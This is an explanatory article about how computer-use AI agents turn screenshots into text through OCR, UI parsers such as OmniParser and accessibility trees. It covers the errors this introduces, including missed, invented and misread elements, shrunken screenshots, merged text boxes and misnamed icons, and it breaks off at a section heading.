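# How computer-use agents misread screens: the limits of OCR and interface parsing

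## How a screen is turned into text for an agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. In many of these agents, separate software first turns a picture of the screen into text, and a language model then chooses the next action from that text, sometimes with the picture alongside. When the text contains a mistake, the model often has nothing to check it against.

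*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026) includes an example of a screen description that left out controls. The agent operated simulated Chinese phone apps, and a small vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) described each screen for it. Near the top of one screen were a city name with a drop-down arrow, a search icon, and a search field with a restaurant chain's name as its suggested query. The description omitted the arrow and the search icon and recorded the search field as plain text. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once where to type, but the agent had only the description, which listed no input field in that part of the screen.

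Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, write one step of such an agent as

*a*ₜ ~ π(*g*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

where *g* is the user's goal, *o*ₜ the observation of the interface at step *t*, *m*ₜ whatever the agent has kept from earlier steps, and *a*ₜ the action. The policy π is the model that picks the action. The observation *o*ₜ is the screen representation: a screenshot, a text list, or both. A mistake in it can outlast the step in which it occurs, because the agent's notes on what it found go into *m*ₜ.

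### Pictures, lists and trees

The simplest way to get text from a screenshot is optical character recognition (OCR), which locates text in an image and returns it as strings with their positions. OCR returns nothing useful for a tick or a slider, because these contain no characters, and it doesn't distinguish a word on a button from a word in a paragraph.

Besides reading text, a user interface (UI) parser detects elements such as buttons and icons in a screenshot and describes each one in words. It outputs a list of the elements, with the position, text and description of each. *GUI-360°* (2025), a benchmark, tests parsing in Word, Excel and PowerPoint by having a model list every clickable element on the screen with its name and bounding box (the rectangle that encloses it). The general-purpose models of the time did badly, and even the best, OpenAI's o3, missed many elements and reached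 an F1 score of only 0.128. (F1 combines the share of real elements that a model finds with the share of its reported elements that are real; 1 is perfect.) Models trained specifically for parsing did much better, which explains why parsers exist as separate programs.

The application can also supply text. An accessibility tree is the structured description of an interface that an application gives to screen readers and other software. For a web page, the nearest equivalent is the DOM (document object model), the browser's structured record of the page's contents. Neither requires image recognition, but both depend on what the application exposes. *AUTO-Explorer* (2025), a system that explores programs to collect training data, gets element names and positions from Windows accessibility data where it can, but uses OCR for Adobe Premiere Pro, which exposes little of this data.

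Grounding means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to, such as the Save button once an agent has decided to press Save. A coordinate-grounded agent gives a point on the screenshot, such as 640 pixels across and 212 down. An element-grounded agent chooses an entry from an element list or tree, and ordinary code works out the point.

A set-of-marks combines the two forms in a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn on its elements, so that a model can identify an element by its number. This can be fiddly in practice. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, the agent receives an accessibility tree, a clean screenshot, a second screenshot with coloured ID labels, and a list of candidate elements. The prompt includes instructions never to confuse the IDs with slide numbers or list indices, to double-check when elements are close together, and to use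 coordinates when the desired element has no ID.

### OmniParser, step by step

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe OmniParser, a freely available UI parser from Microsoft, in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*. They built it because GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, could describe a screen but could not give the exact coordinates of a button. Set-of-marks avoided this problem, but existing systems took the boxes from a page's HTML and so worked only in browsers. OmniParser takes its boxes from the screenshot alone.

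A detector first draws a box around every region that looks clickable. For the first version, Lu and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a standard fast object detector, on about 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages. They took the training boxes from each page's DOM, which records where the links and buttons are, instead of drawing them by hand. The detector thus learned what clickable things look like from web pages, but it also has to work on phones and desktop programs.

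An OCR module separately draws boxes around the text. Many elements therefore get two boxes. A button with a word on it, for example, gets one as a clickable region and another as text. The parser merges the two sets and removes boxes that overlap by more than 90 percent. In later versions, text inside a detected region also becomes that region's content.

A captioning model describes the regions that have no text. It receives each icon as a small crop and writes what the icon is for. The first version used BLIP-2, an existing image-captioning model, which tended to describe how icons looked. It captioned one icon "a grey and white image of a gear wheel". Lu and colleagues then trained it further on 7,185 icons that GPT-4o had described by function, and it captioned the same icon "Settings".

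Every box now gets a number, which a simple algorithm places so that it covers as little of the neighbouring boxes as possible. GPT-4V receives the numbered screenshot, the list of texts and descriptions, and the task, and has to answer with a box number. The agent then clicks the centre of that box, which is at ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/2) if the box has opposite corners (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂).

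The written list improves accuracy considerably, even though the model can also see the screenshot. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V 112 instructions, such as a request to click on the settings. It picked the right box 70.5 percent of the time with the numbered screenshot alone, and 93.8 percent of the time with the list added. On screens with more than 40 boxes, the list raised accuracy from 62 to 90 percent.

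A second comparison tests the parts of the pipeline separately on ScreenSpot, a grounding benchmark of over 600 screenshots. GPT-4V averaged 16.2 percent without any parser and 58.4 percent with boxes from a general-purpose detector but no icon descriptions. Adding descriptions raised the score to 68.7 percent, and switching to the purpose-trained detector raised it to 73.0. A model that relies on descriptions to find the right box is likely to choose the wrong one when a description is wrong. Lu and colleagues list misinterpreted icons among OmniParser's failures, along with repeated elements and boxes too coarse to click.

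The architecture has changed little since. According to Microsoft's change log, OmniParser 1.5 (November 2024) detects small icons more finely and predicts whether a user can interact with each element. Microsoft Research's leaflet *OmniParser for Pure Vision-Based GUI Agent* (2025) also lists better removal of duplicate boxes and a switch from BLIP-2 to the lighter Florence-2 for captioning.

Version 2, from early 2025, kept YOLOv8 and Florence-2 but trained them on more data, and it detects small elements better. According to Microsoft's model card, giving the captioner smaller images helped cut processing time by 60 percent, to an average of 0.6 seconds per screen on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. In *OmniParser V2*, Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues tested it on ScreenSpot Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screens with tiny icons. Adding the parser raised GPT-4o's score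 from 0.8 to 39.6 percent, which means the pair still got about three targets in five wrong.

In July 2026 Microsoft added a newer detector, YOLOv9-E, and kept version 2's captioning model. The new detector builds on code released under the permissive MIT licence. Earlier detectors are under the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish its source code. Many companies avoid software with this requirement.

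### A settings window as an element list

Suppose a small settings window has a single row. At the left is the label "Weekly report to". After it come a text field containing billing@example.com, a gear icon that opens the delivery options, and a switch that decides whether the report goes out at all. The switch is on. A parser of OmniParser's kind would produce roughly this list, with boxes in pixels:

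| No. | Type | Box (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) | Interactive | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | text | 24, 40, 164, 60 | no | Weekly report to |
| 1 | icon | 180, 34, 420, 66 | yes | billing@example.com |
| 2 | icon | 436, 38, 460, 62 | yes | Settings |
| 3 | icon | 476, 38, 520, 62 | yes | a toggle switch |

An agent told to stop the report would answer 3, and code would turn that into a click at (498, 50). But the list doesn't record that the switch is on, so an agent told to make sure the report goes out might also answer 3 and turn the switch off.

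The conversion loses other information too. Entry 1 is labelled an "icon" because the format has only two types, icon and text. Cua's *Set-of-Mark*, the documentation of a library based on OmniParser, describes the same two types, along with a box, an interactivity flag and a confidence score. The only hint that one can type in entry 1 is that its content looks like an email address, and nothing shows whether somebody entered that address or it is a grey example that will vanish at the first keystroke. The conversion also drops colour, and with it the usual sign that a control is disabled. Only their similar vertical coordinates suggest that the four entries belong together.

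Richer formats can record an element's type or state. *ScreenParse* (2026) sorts elements into 55 types, including switch, checkbox and text input. Xu and Wang's format has a place for "on" or "off" after every switch and a marker for fields that show only a placeholder. These entries can still be wrong. If their screen-reading model leaves out a switch's state, the program that processes its output counts the switch as off, even if it is on.

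A screen has two dimensions and a list has one, so turning a screen into text requires putting its elements in order, and that order can affect an agent's performance. Xu and Wang gave a trained agent every element correctly, but in the order their screen-reading model tended to use instead of the top-to-bottom order the agent was trained on. Its success rate fell by 21.8 percentage points. Some of that loss presumably comes from unfamiliarity, since an agent trained on the other order might have done better.

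### What can go wrong with an entry

Leaving order aside, an element list can be wrong in five ways.

| Error | Meaning | In the settings window |
|---|---|---|
| Missed element | The screen shows the element and the list has no entry for it | No entry for the gear |
| Invented element | The entry matches nothing on the screen | A fifth entry, "Save", although the window has no such button |
| Misread element | The entry has the wrong text or the wrong state | "bi11ing@example.com", or a switch listed as off |
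| Misplaced element | The box has the wrong position or size | Entry 3's box lies over the gear |
| Misnamed element | The description gives the wrong function | The gear appears as "brightness" |

Any of the five can be a silent error, a misreading that produces no warning, so the agent carries on as if the reading were correct. An element-grounded agent cannot press an element that was missed, however well it reasons. Xu and Wang compared their agent's actions when it was given correct text with the elements the screen-reading model had found. About 12 percent of the agent's actions on elements involved something the model had missed. A misplaced element is worse in one respect, because the agent makes the correct choice and logs it, but the click lands on something else.

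Xu and Wang also counted errors, on 1,007 screenshots with 38,579 elements. Their screen-reading model missed 8,514 elements, or 22 percent. It got the text wrong for 1,297 elements and the state wrong for 74, and 17.24 percent of the entries it wrote matched nothing on the screen. Xu and Wang also use "misread" for missed elements, and they do not count misplaced or misnamed elements separately. In the main experiment, an agent completed 87.5 percent of its tasks when given correct text and 43.0 percent when given this model's output.

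We can infer little about better parsers from these totals. Xu and Wang ran a four-billion-parameter model on half-size screenshots, a low-compute configuration they chose because it left a gap to study. The proportions are more interesting, and missed elements were by far the most common error. The model got only 74 states wrong, but this is weak evidence that it reads states well, because most elements on a screen have no state.

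Small models, at least, still misread screens when they skip the text step. In *UIAnchor*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed failures of two compact open models that act directly on phone screenshots. They attributed 59.3 percent of the failures to errors involving elements, clicks and actions, and most of the rest to planning. They divide perception errors more coarsely than the scheme above, into coverage failures, where the software misses an element, and semantic failures, where it finds the element but the element's function remains ambiguous. They warn that the proportions may differ for larger systems.

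### Why text has lasted

The strongest models of 2026 read screenshots directly. According to Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), Ari Weinstein and James Sun, who lead OpenAI's computer-use product, say agents have been able to do anything a person can do with a computer since the arrival of Astra, the company's current model line. Text is still used alongside such models for fairly mundane reasons.

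One reason to turn a screen into text is to save money. A small macOS tool by awlevin, *typesafe-computer-use*, runs OCR on the screen, uses a classifier to pick the next action, and clicks, for about $0.0002 a step. On Xu and Wang's platform, a run from screenshots took about 7.2 times as much GPU time as a run from text. But the simulator supplied the text ready-made, while the screenshot runs needed a model to produce it. The result therefore supports using text from the application much more strongly than using text parsed from pixels.

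Text saves money when the description of the screen is kept short, but it can be very long. Bai and colleagues cite raw DOMs of up to 800,000 tokens, the word fragments used to measure a language model's input, although pruning can reduce a page to around a thousand. They also cite a screenshot agent, Aguvis, that used 1,196 input tokens per step, while comparable text agents used 4,000 to 6,000.

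Some models accept only text, so they cannot operate a screen without a parser or a tree. OmniTool, Microsoft's kit for controlling a Windows 11 virtual machine through OmniParser, works with one such model, DeepSeek's R1.

An entry number also identifies exactly one entry. If the model answers "3", a program can check that entry's content against a list of forbidden actions before the agent acts. With coordinates such as (498, 50), the program must first look up what is at that point. This advantage depends entirely on the entry being correct, but it applies even to a model that gives excellent coordinates.

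Text also makes an agent's logs easy to store, search and compare. After retraining their screen-reading model, Xu and Wang took the 47 failed runs from four persistently difficult kinds of task and followed a fixed procedure to compare the model's lists with the correct ones, step by step. The first discrepancy was an ordering error in 26 runs and a misread input field in 21. With only screen recordings, someone would have had to watch all 47 runs. Microsoft added local logging to OmniTool in March 2025 so that users could turn their logs into training data.

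Which form a tool uses depends a good deal on where it runs. Awlevin's tool relies on OCR. OmniTool and Cua's library use a UI parser, and according to Microsoft's product page *OmniParser V2*, the parser now powers several of the company's own and third-party agent systems. Tools that control a browser can access the DOM, whether or not they pass it to the model. One example is the browser automation tool in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. Muralidharan (2026), in *Browser automation tool in Microsoft Foundry is now GA*, describes it as a set of managed browsers with a live view and human control. Among research agents for phones, Zhou and colleagues list AutoDroid, MobileGPT and V-Droid as reading the accessibility tree. Their own UIAnchor parses the screenshot so it can keep working when an app's tree is missing or incomplete.

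## Reading small, faint or unusual text

OCR software first finds the regions of a screenshot that contain text, then recognises the characters in each region. If it misses a region, the text there never reaches the element list. If it misreads a character, the list contains a mistake that looks like correct text.

### How OCR finds and recognises text

The free engine EasyOCR uses one neural network to find text and another to read it. The detector, CRAFT, estimates how likely each pixel is to be at the centre of a character or in the gap between two characters of the same word. It then links neighbouring characters and draws a box around each group. The recogniser reads across the box in narrow vertical strips. For each strip, it estimates the probability of every character in its alphabet and of a "blank", which means that no new character starts there. A final rule merges consecutive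 repeats of a character and then drops the blanks, so the strips 1, 1, blank, 0, blank, 0 become "100". If the zeros are so close together that no strip between them is read as blank, the result is "10".

Tesseract is an older engine with more steps. It converts the image to black and white, straightens it, finds the lines, picks out connected shapes and recognises characters, according to *Improving Applicability of Deep Learning based Token Classification models during Training* (2025). Recent versions use a neural network to recognise the characters. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) reports that recognisers typically take only one line of text at a time, and that EasyOCR, Tesseract and PaddleOCR split text into lines internally. An error in finding the lines therefore gives the recogniser bad input.

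Faint text often disappears when the OCR engine converts the screenshot to black and white, before it tries to recognise any letters. The conversion uses a cut-off between light and dark, and pale grey letters on a white background can become white. Interfaces deliberately use pale grey for elements such as disabled controls and hints in empty fields. Shadows and patterned backgrounds can leave dark patches after the conversion, which the engine may mistake for parts of letters. Overlapping windows also cause errors because OCR does not distinguish between windows. A dialog can cover the end of "Delete drafts older than 30 days" and leave only "Delete drafts" visible, or the dialog's first line can seem to continue a sentence from the window behind it.

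Tight spacing can cause errors in both detection and recognition. When lines sit close together, the tail of a "g" can touch a letter below it, and the detector may put both lines into a single box, which the recogniser then treats as one line. When neighbouring letters touch, the recogniser can misread them, such as "rn" as "m" or "cl" as "d".

Unusual fonts are a smaller problem for most software. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models understand text in an image as well as they understand text they receive directly. The models performed similarly with Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria, but generally did worse with Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. Such fonts appear mainly in logos, games and decorated web pages.

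An OCR engine can output only the characters in its alphabet. EasyOCR supports over 80 languages, according to *Zero-shot OCR Accuracy of Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), but a developer chooses which of them to load. An engine set up for English will probably return the Polish city "Łódź" as "Lodz" or something worse, and an agent that searches the output for the exact name won't find it.

### What a large screenshot loses when it shrinks

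Vision-language models have a further problem with small text, because many services limit the size of the images they process. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rule for Claude models. An image of width *w* and height *h* uses ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ tokens, one for each 28-pixel square. Claude's standard tier allows 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels on the longer side, and its high-resolution tier allows 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels. An image that exceeds either limit is shrunk, with its proportions intact, until it meets both.

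A 4K display has 3840 × 2160 pixels. On the standard tier, its screenshot shrinks to 1456 × 819 and uses 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. One more pixel of width would start a 53rd column and raise the total to 1,590. On the high-resolution tier, the screenshot shrinks to 2576 × 1449 and uses 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens, which is exactly the limit.

Developers may also shrink screenshots themselves. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends 1280 × 720 as a starting point for the Claude 4.6 models. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends the "original" detail setting, which preserves screenshots of up to 10.24 million pixels, enough for a 4K screenshot (8.3 million). The table shows what happens to a capital letter 10 pixels tall and a checkbox 16 pixels wide.

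| Setting | Image the model receives | Pixels kept | Capital letter | Checkbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original detail | 3840 × 2160 | 100% | 10 px | 16 px |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2576 × 1449 | 45% | 6.7 px | 10.7 px |
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 | 14% | 3.8 px | 6.1 px |
| Developer shrinks to 720p | 1280 × 720 | 11% | 3.3 px | 5.3 px |

A capital E has three bars and two gaps, so drawing it clearly takes at least five rows of pixels. Below that size, grey shading at the edges preserves only a little information.

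In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured how tall capital letters had to be for a model to read random five-character codes exactly right half the time. They printed the codes in black on a small white label, ringed the label in red to make it easy to find, and placed it on plain grey images of four sizes. On the smallest image, 1024 × 768, a height of six pixels or less was enough for all seven models.

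The image closest in size to a 4K screenshot was 4096 × 3072. To read half the codes correctly in that image, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 6.5 pixels tall under the high-resolution limits and 9.9 under the standard ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 needed 8.1 and 12.5. A 4K screenshot shrinks slightly less than this image, so menu text with 10-pixel capitals should be readable under the high-resolution limits and close to the limit of readability under the standard ones. But 50% accuracy is very low for automation, and Vohra and Xu made the test easier by leaving out look-alikes such as O and 0.

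Screens are still much easier to read than photographs. Tang and Shin (2026) found in *Hawkeye* that vision-language models begin to fail when clean digital text is about 5 pixels tall and when text in real-world footage is about 20 pixels tall. The threshold for a remote desktop streamed as compressed video is probably somewhere in between.

A model may also recognise text but fail to use it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on questions it could answer correctly when given the text directly. Its recognition rate rose from 49 to 86 percent as characters grew from 9 to 15 pixels. At 15 pixels, it answered 64 percent of the questions from the image and 79 percent from its own transcript of it. It needed 24-pixel characters to reach 81 percent from the image alone. Writing the text down first seems to help a model use what it has read, which supports including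 a text step.

OCR can also help with small text because an engine that runs on the user's own computer can read the full screenshot before it is shrunk. Without OCR, a developer can enlarge the interface through the display settings, send only part of the screen, or let the agent zoom in before it acts.

### When the words are right and the click is wrong

OCR draws boxes based on the layout of text, which often doesn't match the boundaries of controls. Suppose a page has two links on one line, "Cancel" from *x* = 40 to 96 and "Delete account" from *x* = 112 to 228. If OCR merges them, the element list has one entry, "Cancel Delete account", with a box from 40 to 228. An agent trying to cancel chooses that entry because it contains the word "Cancel". The click lands at the centre of the box, *x* = (40 + 228)/2 = 134, which is on "Delete account".

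Microsoft Research describes one such case among OmniParser's failures. The task was to click the word "MORE", but OCR returned only a larger box around the word, and the centre of that box lay outside the link. The OCR module cannot distinguish the clickable part of a text region from the rest, so the researchers planned to train a single model to both read text and detect clickable regions. Later versions attach text to the clickable region around it, which should work better when the detector has found the link. If it hasn't, the agent still has only the coarse text box.

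Splitting a line usually does less harm to clicks. If a button's label runs over two lines and OCR returns two entries, the centre of either one still lies on the button. But splitting can change what the agent copies. If OCR splits the amount "1 250.00" at the space into "1" and "250.00", an agent that copies only the second entry gets an amount that is 1,000 too low.

Even an accurate bounding box can lead to a wrong click if software misinterprets its coordinates. On many Macs, a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for mouse clicks, so a button at (800, 600) in the image needs a click at (400, 300). *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes confusing coordinate systems as a common failure. Its tool for desktop agents clicks the centre of an OCR line when visible text is the best evidence, and it converts all positions to one coordinate system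 before the agent receives them. Coordinates also need converting when a screenshot has been shrunk. Skipping the conversion misplaces every click in a consistent way, which makes the mistake easier to diagnose than a merged line.

### How well OCR engines read screens

Three measures are standard for extracted elements. Let TP be the number of extracted elements that are correct, FP the number of extracted elements that are wrong, and FN the number of real elements that the software failed to extract. Then

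precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when software invents or misreads elements, and recall falls when it misses them. F1 is high only when both are high. The same formulas work for words.

OCR engines read clean documents well. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) reports that Tesseract reads 97 to 98 percent of characters correctly on them. Results on screens are lower and less consistent. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of images collected from the web, scored engines on the words they found in images that were often screenshots or product pictures. *WebPII* (2026) used screenshots of web pages, but it tested whether OCR combined with a small language model could find fields containing private data.

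| Engine | Words in web images: precision | Words in web images: recall | Private fields: precision | Private fields: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR | 56.7% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 31.0% |
| EasyOCR | 44.2% | 46.9% | 67.6% | 30.7% |
| Tesseract | 18.4% | 17.7% | 49.8% | 48.6% |

Tesseract came last by a wide margin on words but had the best recall on private fields. *WebPII* attributes the low scores in its test mainly to the engines returning a box for each word, while the correct answers have a box for each whole field. Tesseract was also the fastest in that test, at 0.45 seconds per screenshot on an ordinary processor. The others took 1.6 to 4.7 times as long, even with a graphics processor. Because the rankings vary this much between tests, a developer has to try the engines on the screens the agent will use.

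Yohena and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Context-Guided Image Understanding for Agentic Software Development*, tested word reading on 36 screenshots of the Scratch programming editor. On sharp images of 1280 × 900 pixels, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 1.000, with or without text from Microsoft's Azure OCR service. The scoring method partly explains this result, because the researchers made the answer key by checking and correcting GPT-5.4's own reading, and they ignored capitalisation, punctuation and single characters.

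The screenshots were then shrunk, enlarged again and compressed. At a width of 640 pixels, F1 was about 0.81 with and without OCR. At 320 pixels, it was 0.686 for GPT-5.4 alone and 0.515 when the model also received the OCR text, even though the model could see the screenshot and was asked to correct that text. OmniParser detected nothing in 34 of the 36 screenshots at 320 pixels.

### The MobileDreamer audit

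Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) checked text extraction on app screens by hand in *MobileDreamer*. Their system helps a phone agent plan by predicting, as text, what the screen will contain after an action. To get its data, it turns screenshots into lists of elements, each with a label, text and position. The extractor is PaddleOCR-VL, a compact vision-language model that is different from the PaddleOCR engine in the table above.

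Three annotators checked 300 randomly chosen screenshots against the text and location of each extracted element. They labelled each element correct, misread or hallucinated (invented). They also marked as missed any visible element of a kind that the extractor should have listed but did not.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision, over all elements | 96.8% |
| Recall, over all elements | 88.7% |
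| F1, over all elements | 92.6% |
| Screens with at least one misread element | 12.5% |
| Screens with at least one invented element | 5.2% |
| Screens with at least one missed element | 23.4% |

Missed elements were the most common error, as they were for Xu and Wang's much weaker model. A screen can have more than one type of error, so between 23.4 and 41.1 percent of screens had at least one error.

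The averages look much better than the screen rates because a screen has many elements and one mistake barely moves the average. If a payment screen has 40 elements and the extractor misreads only the amount, its precision on that screen is 97.5 percent. The measures also weight every element equally, whether it is the recipient's name or a line in the footer. Agents usually pass through many screens, and if misreadings were independent across screens, a ten-screen task would include at least one 74 percent of the time (1 − 0.875¹⁰). The true figure is probably lower because successive screens in one app often share elements, but the same misreading would then recur from screen to screen.

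The audit does not record which errors would have changed an agent's action, or how often the annotators agreed. The screen rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of screenshots (12.5 percent of 300 is 37.5), so they must involve some averaging that Cao and colleagues do not explain. They consider the noise tolerable because their agent still receives the real screenshot and uses the predicted text only as extra evidence. An agent that works from the list alone cannot check it against the screenshot.

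### From characters to account numbers

Suppose an engine gets 99 percent of characters right, and an agent has to copy a 12-character account number. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole number is right is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

or about 89 percent. Roughly one account number in nine would contain an error. At 97.5 percent per character, the middle of the range for Tesseract on clean documents, the chance falls to 74 percent. For a list of twenty such numbers at 99 percent accuracy, the chance that every one is right is only 9 percent.

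Errors often cluster, however, which raises the share of account numbers that are read entirely correctly. At 99 percent accuracy, 100 account numbers of 12 characters each contain 12 wrong characters on average. If each wrong character falls in a different number, 88 numbers are correct, but if all 12 fall in the same number, 99 are. Independent errors are therefore close to the worst case for this accuracy.

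Because errors cluster, average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliably a recogniser will read any particular number. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* attributes most of the remaining errors in engines as accurate as Tesseract, EasyOCR and TrOCR to characters that look alike. An account number full of 0s and 8s is more likely to be misread than one full of 4s and 7s, and a column in small grey type is more likely to be misread than the headings above it. Published accuracy figures also come largely from ordinary words, where the surrounding letters help a recogniser identify each character in a way that the digits of an account number don't.

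### Unreadable text and plausible words

OCR engines such as Tesseract and EasyOCR return a confidence score with each piece of text. A program can stop the agent or ask a person when the score is low. But a high score doesn't guarantee a correct reading, since a sharp lowercase "l" can look exactly like a "1". Text that the engine never found has no score. Some pipelines discard text with a low score, so an uncertain reading becomes a missed element. If the element list has no field for the score, the agent can't tell which entries are doubtful.

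Vision-language models can also fail by writing a word that fits instead of the one shown. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) rendered 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text after altering about 5 percent of the characters. In one version, they shuffled the letters inside words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Every character remained fully legible. They then measured what share of each of 15 systems' errors on the shuffled English words restored the original word. The share was zero for Tesseract and Gemini-3-Flash, 24 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, and 59 percent for olmOCR-2, a model trained specifically for OCR.

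On document pages, shuffling the letters within words had a modest overall effect, raising GPT-5.4-mini's word error rate by about two percentage points. The effect still matters for an agent that has to open a file with a misspelt name or copy an unusual surname, because the model may "correct" the spelling without any sign that it has done so. When Lee and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-VL-4B to read single highlighted words, it restored 8 to 10 percent of shuffled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more. It never restored words whose letters had been replaced with random ones, which is mildly reassuring for account numbers, since they don't resemble words.

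The alterations also caused errors elsewhere on the page. When other words were shuffled, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40 to 2.93 percent, while Tesseract's rose only from 0.40 to 0.57 percent. So the errors are not independent here either. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, where all five vision-language models deviated more from altered text than the traditional OCR systems did.

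Unreadable text is a separate problem, because the right response is to leave it out. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this with blurred or partly hidden documents, such as a prescription on which the dosage unit is clear but the frequency is not.

Models can often recognise that they can't read something, at least when the question gives them that option. Vohra and Xu asked seven models whether each code was readable. For codes far below the readable size, no model claimed to have read more than 14 percent. The researchers also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in photographs, where one answer option was that the image showed too little detail. When the detail was lost, Claude and Gemini models chose that option about half the time. But Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 percent of these cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent for Claude.

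A model can guess likely answers from a photograph or an interface, but not from a random code. If a blurred button sits next to "Cancel", for example, the model can guess that it says "OK" and will usually be right. Lee and colleagues' prompt told models to output only the document's text, which left them no way to express doubt. A prompt for reading screens can instead ask the model to mark unreadable text. With Claude, an unsure reply was a good signal for when to zoom in.

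## Finding icons and naming what they do

OCR can describe a button marked "Delete" by copying its label. If the button has only a picture of a bin, software has to recognise that the picture is a control and then describe it in words that appear nowhere on the screen.

The right description of an icon also depends on the program. A magnifying glass usually means search in a web browser and zoom in an image editor. Three horizontal lines open a menu in many apps and align a paragraph in a word processor. People work out the meaning from the rest of the window, or remember what happened when they last pressed the button. A UI parser like OmniParser can do neither, because its captioning model receives only a small crop of each icon.

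Microsoft Research describes a task that an agent failed because OmniParser mislabeled an icon. The agent had to find the "More information" button, an icon of three dots in the upper right of the screen. OmniParser drew a box around the icon, but the captioner described it as "a loading or buffering indicator", which three dots do mean in some programs. The captioner never received a whole screen as input, in training or in use, so the researchers suggested training one that takes the full image into account.

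Training the captioner to name functions instead of appearances also made its mistakes harder to correct. The captions leave out what an icon looks like, so when the function is wrong, a model working from the list alone cannot infer that three dots in a corner probably open a menu. A caption with both would use a few more tokens and let the model reason from the icon's appearance.

### Missed icons and misnamed icons

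A task can fail because the detector missed an icon or because the captioner misnamed it, and the two errors need different fixes. In the settings window described earlier, an agent looking for the delivery options fails if the gear is missing from the list or is labelled "brightness". A developer can tell which error occurred by checking whether any box in the list covers the icon.

A misnamed icon does the most harm when the wrong name fits the task. If the captioner labels a bin icon "archive", an agent told to archive a message will press it, and nothing in the list of icon names will suggest a problem.

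How many icons a detector misses depends partly on its confidence threshold and input size. The detector scores every candidate box and keeps those above the threshold. A low threshold keeps faint icons, but it also keeps patterns in photographs and logos that aren't controls. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a project of Tencent's Hunyuan AI Data Team, used OmniParser 2's detector to count elements on screenshots, with thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 and an input size of 1,280 pixels. Shrinking a 4K screenshot to that size leaves a 16-pixel icon about five pixels wide. An OCR engine working on the full screenshot could read a word beside the icon even if the detector missed the icon.

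Some older systems avoid free-form captions. IconNet, an icon detector for phone screens, assigns each icon to one of 96 types. This prevents strange descriptions, but an icon outside the 96 types has no correct label. Microsoft Research replaced IconNet's output with OmniParser's in a test on Android tasks, and GPT-4V's score rose from 53.0 to 57.7 percent. The replacement changed both the boxes and the names, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The result suggests that a detector trained on web pages can work on phones.

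### How much each failure costs

In Microsoft Research's 2024 test with 112 instructions, the written list raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 70.5 to 93.8 percent. Every instruction referred to a box that the detector had found, so the test measured only whether GPT-4V could connect a box with its function, not how missed icons affect accuracy. The list helped even on screens with fewer than ten boxes, where accuracy rose from 91.3 to 100 percent. On screens with 10 to 40 boxes, it rose from 69.2 to 94.9 percent.

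The detector can also miss the target on ScreenSpot, the grounding benchmark of everyday screens. ScreenSpot labels each target as text or as an icon or widget (a small control such as a switch). The results below come from the same 2024 paper.

| GPT-4V with | Mobile text | Mobile icons | Desktop text | Desktop icons | Web text | Web icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parser | 22.6% | 24.5% | 20.2% | 11.8% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
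| General-purpose detector, no written list | 92.7% | 49.4% | 64.9% | 26.3% | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| General-purpose detector and written list | 94.8% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 44.9% | 83.0% | 45.1% |
| Purpose-trained detector and written list | 93.9% | 57.0% | 91.3% | 63.6% | 81.3% | 51.0% |

On phones and web pages, GPT-4V without a parser was about as bad at text as at icons, because it could rarely give correct coordinates for either. Once the parser's boxes solved that problem, a large gap between text and icons appeared on all three platforms.

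The better detector raised icon accuracy by 3.3 to 18.7 points but changed text accuracy by no more than two points in either direction, presumably because OCR already supplied boxes for the words. The written list raised icon accuracy by a similar amount, 4.3 to 18.6 points. Finding icons and naming them therefore mattered about equally for this parser, and both mattered most on desktop screens.

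The gains from the list are probably overstated, however. Microsoft Research trained its captioner on icons from ScreenSpot's screenshots, which were also used for the 112 instructions, so the captioner had already been trained on many of the icons in both tests. Its captions would probably be worse on an unfamiliar program.

### The gap in everyday programs

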